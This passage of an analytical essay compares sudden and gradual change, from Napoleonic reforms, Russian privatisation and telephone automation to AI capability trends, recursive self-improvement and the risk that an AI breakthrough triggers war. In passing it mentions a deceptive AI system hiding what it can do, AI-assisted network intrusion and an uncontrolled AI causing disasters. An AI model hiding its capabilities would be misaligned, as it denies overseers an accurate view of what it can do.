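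Kopsidis and Bromley offer coal as a rival explanation. Railways and steelmaking created a huge demand for it from the 1840s, and by then English technology helped miners in the Ruhr reach deeper seams. Two of the three territories that became major coal producers by 1900 happened to have been under French rule. Acemoglu and colleagues had repeated their analysis without the coal-rich Ruhr and got similar results, but they kept the rest of the Rhineland, which also had coal. One weakness of the rival model is that it explains the growth of towns partly by the falling share of workers in farming, which is nearly the same change.

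Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, uses data from several hundred Prussian counties and finds no benefit from French rule once he allows for differences between regions. Western Prussia was ahead before the French arrived. Around 1800, manufacturing employed 9.7 per cent of the population in the west and 3.6 per cent in the east, but the share of people living in towns was almost the same in both because much western industry was rural. A study that relied on the size of towns could easily overlook the west's lead.

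The German evidence therefore counts against the idea that sudden, imposed reform must do lasting economic damage, but it only weakly supports the idea that such reform brings prosperity. It also provides little information about the people who lived through the change. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that invasion brought plunder and suffering, and that faster growth later would not prove the reforms made people better off overall.

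They suggest that the French succeeded because they changed so much at once that the old elites could not fully recover their power. This is the opposite of the partial reforms that Hellman describes. But they have no direct evidence for this explanation. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers also returned after Napoleon's defeat and reversed most of the reforms.

### Privatisation and early deaths

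The harm that rapid change does to people is easier to see in the former Soviet Union. The life expectancy of Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, asked whether the speed of privatisation explained why death rates rose more in some countries than others. They defined mass privatisation as transferring at least a quarter of large state companies to private owners within two years, through vouchers and giveaways to managers and workers. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002, adjusting for changes in income, the freeing of prices and trade, and other differences.

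Mass privatisation was associated with a short-term rise of 12.8 per cent in these death rates (95 per cent interval 7.9 to 17.7). It was also associated with a 56 per cent rise in male unemployment, which might explain some of the deaths. Even if the estimate is right, privatisation explains only part of Russia's crisis, because a 12.8 per cent rise in death rates at every age would typically shorten life expectancy by a year or two.

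Stuckler and colleagues found no significant link between mass privatisation and deaths in countries where more than 45 per cent of people belonged to a social organisation such as a union, church or club. This suggests that people coped better with sudden change when they had others to turn to. But the estimate is a 3.4 per cent rise in deaths, with an interval from −5.4 to 12.3, so a substantial effect is still possible.

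Other researchers soon challenged the main result. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski re-examined it with the same data in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?* (2010). The economist John Earle, who had responded in *Mass Privatisation and Mortality* (2009), published another reanalysis with the political scientist Scott Gehlbach in 2010. They found that the link between mass privatisation and mortality was not robust when they recalculated the privatisation measure, allowed a short delay before a policy affects deaths, or allowed each country its own mortality trend. They also found no sign that privatisation had raised mortality across Russia's regions in the early 1990s.

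Alcohol is another possible explanation for the rise in Russian deaths in the early 1990s. Mikhail Gorbachev's government restricted alcohol sales from 1985, and deaths fell. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013), in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, concluded that the end of the campaign accounted for a large share of the rise. Some of the men who died in those years might have died earlier without the campaign. The rise would then have looked like an effect of economic reform only because the two happened at about the same time.

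A study of Russian towns avoids some of these problems, because all the towns had the same national alcohol policy and the same sudden rise in prices in 1992. *Mortality in Transition*, the plan for the project, describes how the researchers matched ten towns that had privatised quickly with ten that had done so slowly. In each town, one industrial company employed at least 7.5 per cent of the population. In the fast towns, at least 90 per cent of state shares passed to private owners within two consecutive years, while in the slow towns less than 50 per cent did. The researchers asked residents about the lives and deaths of their parents, siblings and partners.

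Azarova, Irdam and colleagues (2017) reported in *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* that mortality among working-age men was 13 per cent higher in towns that privatised quickly, after allowing for age, drinking, smoking and other differences. The interval around this estimate runs from 1 to 26 per cent, so the effect could be very small or twice the estimate. The study covers only twenty towns and relies on people's memories of their relatives' lives, which may be poor. The companies that privatised quickly may also have differed from the others in ways that the matching did not account for.

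Still, this is closer to a test of speed than the comparison between countries is. Speed could plausibly matter in these towns because, as *Hazardous alcohol consumption in slow- and fast-privatized Russian industrial towns* explains, the main employer often provided housing and health care as well as jobs. A worker who lost a job there might lose these services too, and had few other places to work. If the state reduced its ownership over several years, the town had more time to find another provider for the services.

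This evidence is about the speed of privatisation, not shock therapy as a whole. Poland freed its prices suddenly but privatised large companies slowly, and its death rates were falling again within a few years. The Czech Republic used vouchers to privatise much of its industry in the early 1990s, yet the life expectancy of Czech men rose over the decade. Rapid privatisation could therefore have been dangerous in Russian company towns but not everywhere.

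### Telephone operators who lost their jobs overnight

A new technology can also change a town suddenly. In the early twentieth century, connecting telephone calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. The telephone company AT&T then replaced operators with machines that let callers dial numbers themselves. Each exchange usually made the switch in a single night.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched from telephone operators to automatic exchanges at different times between 1920 and 1940. The number of young women working as operators fell by between 50 and 80 per cent after a city switched. Operating had provided about 2 per cent of young women's jobs. Yet women who reached working age after the switch were no less likely to have a job than similar women in cities that still used operators.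 More of them worked as typists and secretaries, or in restaurants and other services.

The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced individuals from one census to the next and found that, ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were more likely to have left paid work. Those who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Each city's total employment would not show this loss, because younger women had filled the new jobs.

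The change was sudden in each city but slow across the country. AT&T had automated only a little over half of its network by 1940, and the last manual exchanges survived into the 1970s. At any given time, most cities were not losing their operators. Each switch also took long preparation, because the company had to install new equipment and give customers dial telephones. That made the change easier to foresee, although advance knowledge evidently didn't protect many of the operators.

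The shock was also small. In a city where 10,000 young women had jobs, about 200 would have been operators, and perhaps 130 of those jobs would have disappeared. Other employers could absorb that many people fairly easily. The result would be a poor guide to the effects of a machine that replaced typists, shop assistants and waitresses in the same year.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

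Threshing machines reached English farms much more slowly, but they led to far more unrest. Threshing separates grain from straw, and doing it by hand gave farm labourers much of their winter work. Andrew Meikle, a Scottish millwright, built a successful threshing machine in the 1780s, and farmers in many parts of England adopted similar machines over the next few decades. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to destroy the machines, and the unrest spread across much of southern and eastern England. Labourers also burned barns and demanded higher wages, often in letters signed by an imaginary leader called Captain Swing.

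In *Rage against the Machines*, Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) examined whether the machines caused the riots or were merely a convenient target. They used newspaper advertisements to identify parishes that had machines, then compared these with records of about 3,000 incidents between 1830 and 1832. Riots were roughly twice as common in parishes where they found machines.

Farmers might have bought machines where relations with labourers were already bad, so this comparison alone does not prove that the machines caused the riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type, which nobody had chosen. Heavy soils suited wheat, which early machines threshed better than other grains, so parishes with heavy soil were more likely to have machines for reasons unrelated to local politics. These parishes also had more riots. The method would fail if growing wheat caused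 unrest in some other way, for instance by leaving labourers with less work in winter even without machines.

The effect of the machines also depended on other work being available, and was weaker where labourers could look for jobs elsewhere, such as in a growing manufacturing town nearby. In remote parishes, labourers who lost work to a machine often had to turn to poor relief. The effect was stronger where *enclosure* had made labourers poorer by turning land that villagers had shared into private fields.

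The machines arrived slowly, but violence still broke out suddenly. During the wars with France, many farmers had bought them because labourers were scarce. After 1815, soldiers came home and needed work, and poor harvests in 1828 and 1829 made food more expensive. Machines that had caused little trouble when there was plenty of work now seemed to take the last winter jobs. The riots began when conditions became unbearable, decades after the machines were invented.

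Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé's history *Captain Swing* (1969) counts 387 threshing machines broken in the unrest. The courts sent nearly 500 people to penal colonies in Australia, and 19 were hanged. Even so, the unrest led many farmers in the south to go back to threshing by hand for years. Gradual change may give people time to adjust, but it also gives those who expect to lose from a machine time to organise against it.

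### Who paid and when researchers looked

Speed alone doesn't explain which of these changes led to unrest. The threshing machine spread over decades and contributed to the Swing riots, the largest rural unrest of its time in England, while the telephone exchange changed overnight without anything comparable. The alternatives open to the people who lost out seem to have mattered more. Young women who might have become operators found other work in growing cities, but many English labourers and Russian factory workers had only one main employer or one kind of work available. This fits Huntington's second ratio, in which he expected frustrated people to turn to politics when they had few other ways to improve their lives.

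Speed still matters for people in the middle of their working lives. If an occupation shrinks over thirty years, employers can mostly stop hiring and let older workers retire, but if it shrinks in one year, they have to dismiss people who have spent years learning the job. The later operators and the incumbents faced the same technology in the same cities, and the incumbents did worse because they had already committed themselves to the occupation.

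Who loses also affects whether a reform lasts. In Germany, many of the losers were nobles and guild masters, who had enough influence to resist or reverse reforms once the French army had gone. The English labourers could break machines but had no vote. A reform may therefore be peaceful because the losers had good alternatives or because they were too weak to object, and researchers cannot tell which by counting riots alone.

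A study's conclusion can also depend on which years it covers. Researchers counted deaths within a few years of privatisation in Eastern Europe, followed the telephone operators for about ten years, and measured German towns up to a century after the French invasion. Suppose that, compared with slower reform, rapid reform costs a family 20 a year for five years and then brings it an extra 4 a year. The family would take thirty years to break even. Researchers would judge the reform a failure if they stopped measuring after ten years, and a success if they started after fifty. A worker who was 45 at the start would probably never see a net gain, though his grandchildren might.

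The telephone study is the only one of these that follows both the people who lost their jobs and the people who came after them. A similar study of the Russian towns would have to follow the children who grew up there and compare their incomes and health with those of children in towns that changed more slowly.

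## Measurements and forecasts of how suddenly AI is advancing

AI progress since 2024 looks steady or sudden depending on the measure. An index of many tests has risen at a nearly constant rate, while scores on some individual tests have gone from almost zero to near the maximum within months.

### A steady index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, as Globaia explains in the notes to its chart of the index, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, at 150.

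The best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Another analysis by Epoch AI puts the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

The line therefore became steeper in 2024, and it may also have jumped a little. The record rose from 130 in June 2024 to 142.7 that December. At the old pace of 8 points a year, this gain would have taken about nineteen months instead of six, so by AI Impacts' method the progress came about thirteen months early. That is far less than the 7,000 years for nuclear weapons, but a thirteen-month lead matters a lot in an industry that replaces its best models every few months.

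The same year of AI progress can also look steady on one scale and explosive on another, and neither scale is the true one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks the model can complete half the time. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, put the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. If the horizon grows tenfold while Epoch's index gains 14 points, each point corresponds to tasks about 18 per cent longer, so a straight line on the index is a steep curve in task length.

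METR's tasks have since become too easy to measure the best models reliably. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By March, METR (2026) was warning that its results depended more on how researchers analysed them, because the best models could do most of the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent estimates by up to 20 per cent. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, and the best models reached that level in spring 2026. Chance also matters a lot because there are so few long tasks. A model with an even chance of completing each of 31 tasks could easily complete anywhere from 10 to 21.

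### How a smooth rise produces a sudden score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard software. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9 per cent, from a run with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The two scores from the same day thus differ by 37 points because of the software around the model, a gap more than half as large as the rise since March.

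Test scores can leap like this even if the underlying ability improves smoothly. Suppose a puzzle takes 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and a model's chance of a mistake at each step halves every month.

| Months since the start | Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 73% |
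| 5 | 0.3% | 86% |

Someone who looked only at the first and fourth rows would think there had been a breakthrough, although the rate of improvement never changed. The test also stops measuring improvement once models can pass it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so a model twice as capable could score at most two percentage points higher.

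Some real tasks have the same structure as the test, so such leaps are not always flaws in the test. Breaking into a computer network, for example, may require dozens of steps to go right, so a small gain in reliability could turn a useless tool into a dangerous one. If failed attempts do the attacker little harm, the danger arrives earlier, because even at an 8 per cent success rate, thirty independent attempts give a better than nine in ten chance of at least one success.

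### Faster progress inside one company

Published scores cover only the models that companies have released. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, where they had access to its data on unreleased models and interviewed its researchers. They published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main measurement, which is that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving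 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report on a little-known website. Including models from all developers gives 1.4.

Epoch's public list gives a similar result, but it depends on the end date. The record score rose by about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, then by about 18 points a year, also 1.4 times as fast, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No public model on the list had beaten Fable 5 by the end of August, and extending the second period to then lowers its rate to about 14 points a year.

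METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have sped up by a factor of only 1.2 without AI's help. Researchers still use the models mainly as assistants.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, a gain limited to 55 per cent of the work would only double the company's overall rate of progress, because the rest would take as long as before.

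Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that revealing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledges that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

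How sudden the change looks depends on whether unreleased models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. In a later post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of a model that METR had examined, whose training ended in August or September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, so the public saw this advance about two months after training ended.

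Companies also have to decide when such help with research becomes dangerous. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the company's threshold for accelerating AI research, but Mowshowitz disputes this. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, the first of its public models to get that rating, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

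### Who holds the lead

A sudden advance shifts power most if one developer makes it and keeps the lead. Leads in AI used to last longer. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for almost a year from March 2023, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record run. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the top place changed hands five times among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The competition was less even than these changes make it look. Google DeepMind's two spells at the top lasted 16 and 23 days, so OpenAI held the record for about 94 per cent of that time. But OpenAI's margins were often smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. When Claude Fable 5 took the record in June, it was less than one point ahead of OpenAI's best model, and Epoch's range for each score is about six points wide.

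No company has taken a clear lead since then. In November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), its account of the results, also reports that OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship in September, at about 15 per cent of the cost per task.

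*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by some months. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on Epoch's index in July 2026, a level that OpenAI had first passed in March. In June, the best open-weight model on the list had been about seven months behind. The gap was only about one month in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 soon after OpenAI's o1. Followers benefit because the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, according to an analysis by Epoch AI.

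So far these figures suggest that a few companies hold most of the power to build leading models, but that none has a lasting lead. The lag also matters more if progress speeds up, because a rival three months behind trails by 3.5 points when the frontier gains 14 points a year, and by 7 points when it gains 28.

Most businesses are changing far more slowly than AI models. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they used AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that pace it would take almost five more years to reach half. This should slow any shift in economic power, but a government could use AI for cyberattacks without waiting for ordinary firms to adopt it.

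### The dispute over jumps

The debate over whether AI will advance suddenly predates all of these measurements. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces it to a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson expected a gradual transformation and Yudkowsky expected a very fast one. Christiano later took over the gradualist side, but still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

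His main argument is that a slightly worse but already useful version usually comes before any impressive invention. Companies look hard for cheap ways to improve their products, so they are unlikely to miss a huge and easy improvement. By the same reasoning, AI systems that are mediocre at improving AI should come before systems that are great at it.

Yudkowsky replies that some inventions depend on a missing ingredient rather than greater scale, as with the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the Hiroshima bomb. He adds that brains had been growing for hundreds of millions of years before the step from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans brought language, science and control of the planet. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a small change could improve those skills enormously. He expects AI developers to pick up such gains as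 they go, because they aim directly at useful abilities.

Yudkowsky also argues that steady progress might not look steady to anyone living through it, because regulation could keep moderately capable systems off the market and a deceptive system could hide what it can do.

Evidence from 2026 favours Christiano on self-improvement, because AI is helping researchers work faster before it can replace them. The leap on ARC-AGI-3 supports Yudkowsky's point about appearances. Neither settles the deeper disagreement, because one would also expect a long run of small advances before someone found a missing ingredient.

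In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Katja Grace of AI Impacts introduced a collection of reasons to expect a jump in AI progress. She did not find any compelling yet, but thought she was probably missing something, because many people who had studied the question expected a jump. She also thought a small group could take over the world without a jump, though this seemed less likely to her.

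### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

A feedback loop could produce very fast change even if no ingredient is missing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models several ways in which better AI speeds up AI research. The strength of each loop depends on its *elasticities*, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Suppose 10 per cent better AI makes research 6 per cent faster, and 10 per cent faster research makes AI progress 8 per cent faster. The elasticities are then 0.6 and 0.8, and their product is 0.48.

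If the product is below 1, each trip round the loop adds less than the one before. With a product of 0.48, progress in the simplest case is 1 / (1 − 0.48), or about 1.9, times as fast as without feedback. If the product is above 1, each trip adds more and the acceleration sustains itself. A company could therefore double its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has, while still being well short of self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but are getting stronger. They also warn that AI may improve at AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work.

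Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks how extreme a self-sustaining explosion could be. Many models use the equation

Ȧ = kA^r

where A is the AI's capability, Ȧ is its rate of improvement and k is a constant. If r is above 1, capability reaches infinity on a finite date. Nobody takes the infinity literally, but it suggests an almost vertical rise. Ord objects that AI does not improve continuously. Each system has to help design, train and test the next, and he calls the time for one trip round this loop the *generation time*.

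If the generation time has a minimum, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, so capability stays finite. An infinite rise requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But making chips and training models take time, so Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

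Ord's argument rules out a vertical growth curve, but it allows growth so fast that it would seem instantaneous to a legislature. For example, if capability starts at 2 and each generation adds the square of the current level, capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. With a fixed generation time of three months, this takes one year. Ord also warns that self-improvement could widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, and that larger jumps between releases would leave society less chance to learn from intermediate systems.

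### What researchers expect

Many AI researchers consider explosive progress plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI reaching that level. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. The survey also predates the first reasoning models, and experts in building AI are not necessarily experts on how fast factories can change.

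Recent short-term forecasts have sometimes been too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The forum post on time horizons predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using much of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

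## Whether a sudden AI breakthrough would make war more likely

If AI progress speeds up much further, governments will have to decide how to respond to a rival's lead before anyone knows how large it will become. In the bargaining models, a large, expected shift in power can cause a war that neither side wants. Nobody has yet fought a war over AI, so writers argue mainly from those models and from the history of nuclear weapons. They disagree about whether a breakthrough would shift power enough to matter, and whether a quick one would be more dangerous than a slow one.

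### Why governments might go to war

Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2024 essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers a period in which AI automates scientific research and military technology changes very quickly. Someone who knew nothing else might think such a period was as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. Cotton-Barratt finds even that alarming, because the average risk would rise. If the present risk is 0.5 per cent a year, an even chance of 0.05 per cent or 5 per cent averages about 2.5 per cent, five times the present risk.

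He then asks how a takeoff would affect each of Fearon's explanations for war. The commitment problem would get worse, because governments keep many promises only for fear of punishment. A state with a large enough technological lead could take control of the world and leave nobody able to punish it, so its rivals might see no better option than to attack first. The leading state might also attack if new technology favoured attackers so strongly that even a backward rival could soon do it serious harm.

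Governments would also have more secrets, and more valuable ones. A state with a secret weapon could not prove its strength by using the weapon on a small scale, because its rival might study the weapon and find a response. Without that proof, the rival might overrate its own chances and refuse a reasonable deal, or wrongly conclude that it was about to fall hopelessly behind. Like Fearon, Cotton-Barratt thinks that disputes over things that cannot be divided rarely cause wars, but he can imagine new disputes of this kind, for example if one government wanted nobody to build powerful AI and another insisted on building it.

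The other reasons concern how leaders and the public might react. Leaders would have no similar events to learn from, and could make large mistakes while acting in ways that looked sensible. A dictator might hope to rule through AI without other people's support, and would then have less reason to care how unpopular a nuclear war would be. Democratic leaders might stop expecting elections to decide their future. Frightened people may become more attached to their country's independence, which would make it harder to give an international body any power over AI.

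Cotton-Barratt doesn't trust any particular estimate of the risk, but after some years of thinking about it he can't say whether all-out war is a smaller danger than uncontrolled AI or permanent totalitarian rule.

Rendall and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of measuring AI. A government can count a rival's missiles and aircraft, but tests of AI systems are imprecise and often misleading, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about who was ahead. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had compromised its forces. Both could then go to war expecting to win. To make up for its weakness, a state that is falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union partly automated that decision with its "dead hand" system.

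In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by the American research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes how a war could start without anyone choosing it. Automated weapons could escalate a clash before any leader understood what was happening, much as automated trading sent share prices plunging within minutes in the "flash crash" of 2010. Brundage also expects rapid progress in AI to tempt states into attacking early. The superpowers had years to develop the ideas and habits of communication that kept the Cold War fairly stable, whereas AI could transform the strategic position within weeks or months.

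These writers show that a takeoff could create several motives for war, but a motive doesn't make an attack likely, and Rendall and colleagues themselves give good reasons for doubt. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and an attack might fail to stop the rival's work. The two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think a government would be most tempted to attack if it could see that an intelligence explosion was under way in the other country. A race could also make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

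### Whether AI could end nuclear deterrence

Fearon is much less worried about great-power war than the writers who use his theory. In his essay for the RAND collection, he argues that AI is unlikely to free any country from the danger of nuclear retaliation. A state with far better drones and a far larger economy still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could destroy some of the invader's cities. If that remains true, reaching advanced AI first brings no sudden leap in military power that would justify panic now.

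Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. In a November 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways AI might remove that ability. It might help an attacker find and destroy every enemy weapon at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or improve missile defences until few warheads got through.

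All three would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker will destroy all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all ten, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so even one survivor would probably deprive the attacker of any meaningful victory.

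The defender can also respond by building decoys, moving its missile launchers more often, or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Many of these measures require no advanced AI. Nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on the real target, so a president would have to stake the country's survival on an untested plan. Fearon adds that no amount of intelligence can predict some things, such as the result when a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans.

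Fearon compares some of the discussion to a game whose players invent the rules as they go along. If writers can assume that AI has any power the laws of physics allow, he argues, every defence fails and the only policy that makes sense is to stop all AI research. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People who knew nothing of viruses, for example, could hardly have imagined biological warfare.

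That reply is fair, but it applies to unknown defences as well as unknown weapons. The practical weakness in Fearon's argument is that countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that what matters is how fast AI progress turns into military advantage compared with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes in one year and the countermeasures take three, the two years in between are dangerous, even if deterrence is secure in the long run. During that period, a government that feared for its weapons might spread them out, allow less time for decisions or delegate authority to launch them. Each step would make an accidental war more likely.

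Deterrence also limits domination, though it does not prevent all coercion. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about fifteen times as large as Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters that Moscow considers vital. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally would not have this protection. Karl Mueller argues in the RAND collection that a leader who wrongly believes deterrence is about to fail may behave just as dangerously as one who is right.

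Fearon mainly worries that AI will make it easier for individuals and small groups to build weapons of mass destruction and to spread distrust through propaganda. The United States and China share an interest in stopping them from building such weapons, but the same AI systems would be hard to restrict because they have many legitimate uses.

### Many small steps instead of one leap

A government planning a preventive attack needs some idea of when the danger will arrive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr doubts that governments will have this with AI. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, at different times in different fields, with no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. Even a major discovery usually takes years to become a tested drug or a working weapon. As he sees it, neither the American nor the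 Chinese leadership currently expects a sudden strategic defeat, and Chinese experts mostly regard the competition as gradual and think a country can gain as much from using AI widely as from building the best model.

Measurements of AI progress partly support him, since capability on a broad index has risen fairly steadily and no developer has kept a large lead for long. But they also show progress speeding up inside at least one company. A thousand small steps could happen within a year or two, and a rival that missed the first few hundred might experience the change as a sudden leap.

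Gradual progress doesn't remove the motive for war, since small shifts can add up, as in Krainin's model. But without a threshold, there is no obvious date to attack. A cautious government might keep putting off an attack until it was no longer useful, while a nervous one might treat any alarming report as the last warning. Mazarr accepts that perceptions could matter more than the real pace. He thinks leaders will notice that progress is slow and uneven, which should calm them, but whether they notice depends on how much of a rival's work they can see.

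Mazarr is more concerned about a series of smaller disasters that AI helps cause, such as an engineered disease or an attack on the power grid. Bombing another country's data centres would do little to prevent most of them. These disasters could still lead to war if one government blamed another for an attack by terrorists or by an AI system that nobody controlled.

### The argument for reaching AGI quickly

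In an essay for the same RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps draws nearly the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. She argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while knowing little about each other's intentions. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so the uncertain period could be long.

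Shortening the period of uncertainty would leave less time for a mistake to start a war. If the risk of war were 0.5 per cent in each uncertain year, the total risk would be about 9.5 per cent over twenty years and 2.5 per cent over five. The faster path would be safer unless haste raised the yearly risk to about 2 per cent.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. It could simulate how a blockade or sanctions would affect the other side, and warn leaders about consequences they had overlooked. If rival governments used similar methods, they might at least agree on what was likely to happen. She wants them to share standards for these simulations without having to share the systems.

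Her case for speed rests on the assumption that governments and major companies can see one another's test results and roughly how much computing power they use, even if the details of their systems stay secret. But she admits that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it. A close race speeds up progress but also makes hiding more tempting, so it may well destroy the transparency that is supposed to make fast progress safe. The collection's editors raise the same doubt.

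Better information would also solve only part of the problem, because it would not make the stronger side's promises easier to trust. Kreps's proposal could prevent a war that began with a false alarm, but it would not reassure a government that correctly saw its rival about to become dominant, and might even help that government choose when to attack. The most useful parts of her proposal, such as public tests and tracking of computing power, don't require faster development.

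### Whether a breakthrough could be too fast to attack

In the bargaining models, a government that sees no chance of a rival's breakthrough has no motive for a preventive war. It might seem to follow that an extremely fast breakthrough would be safer than a slow one, because it would be over before anyone could respond.

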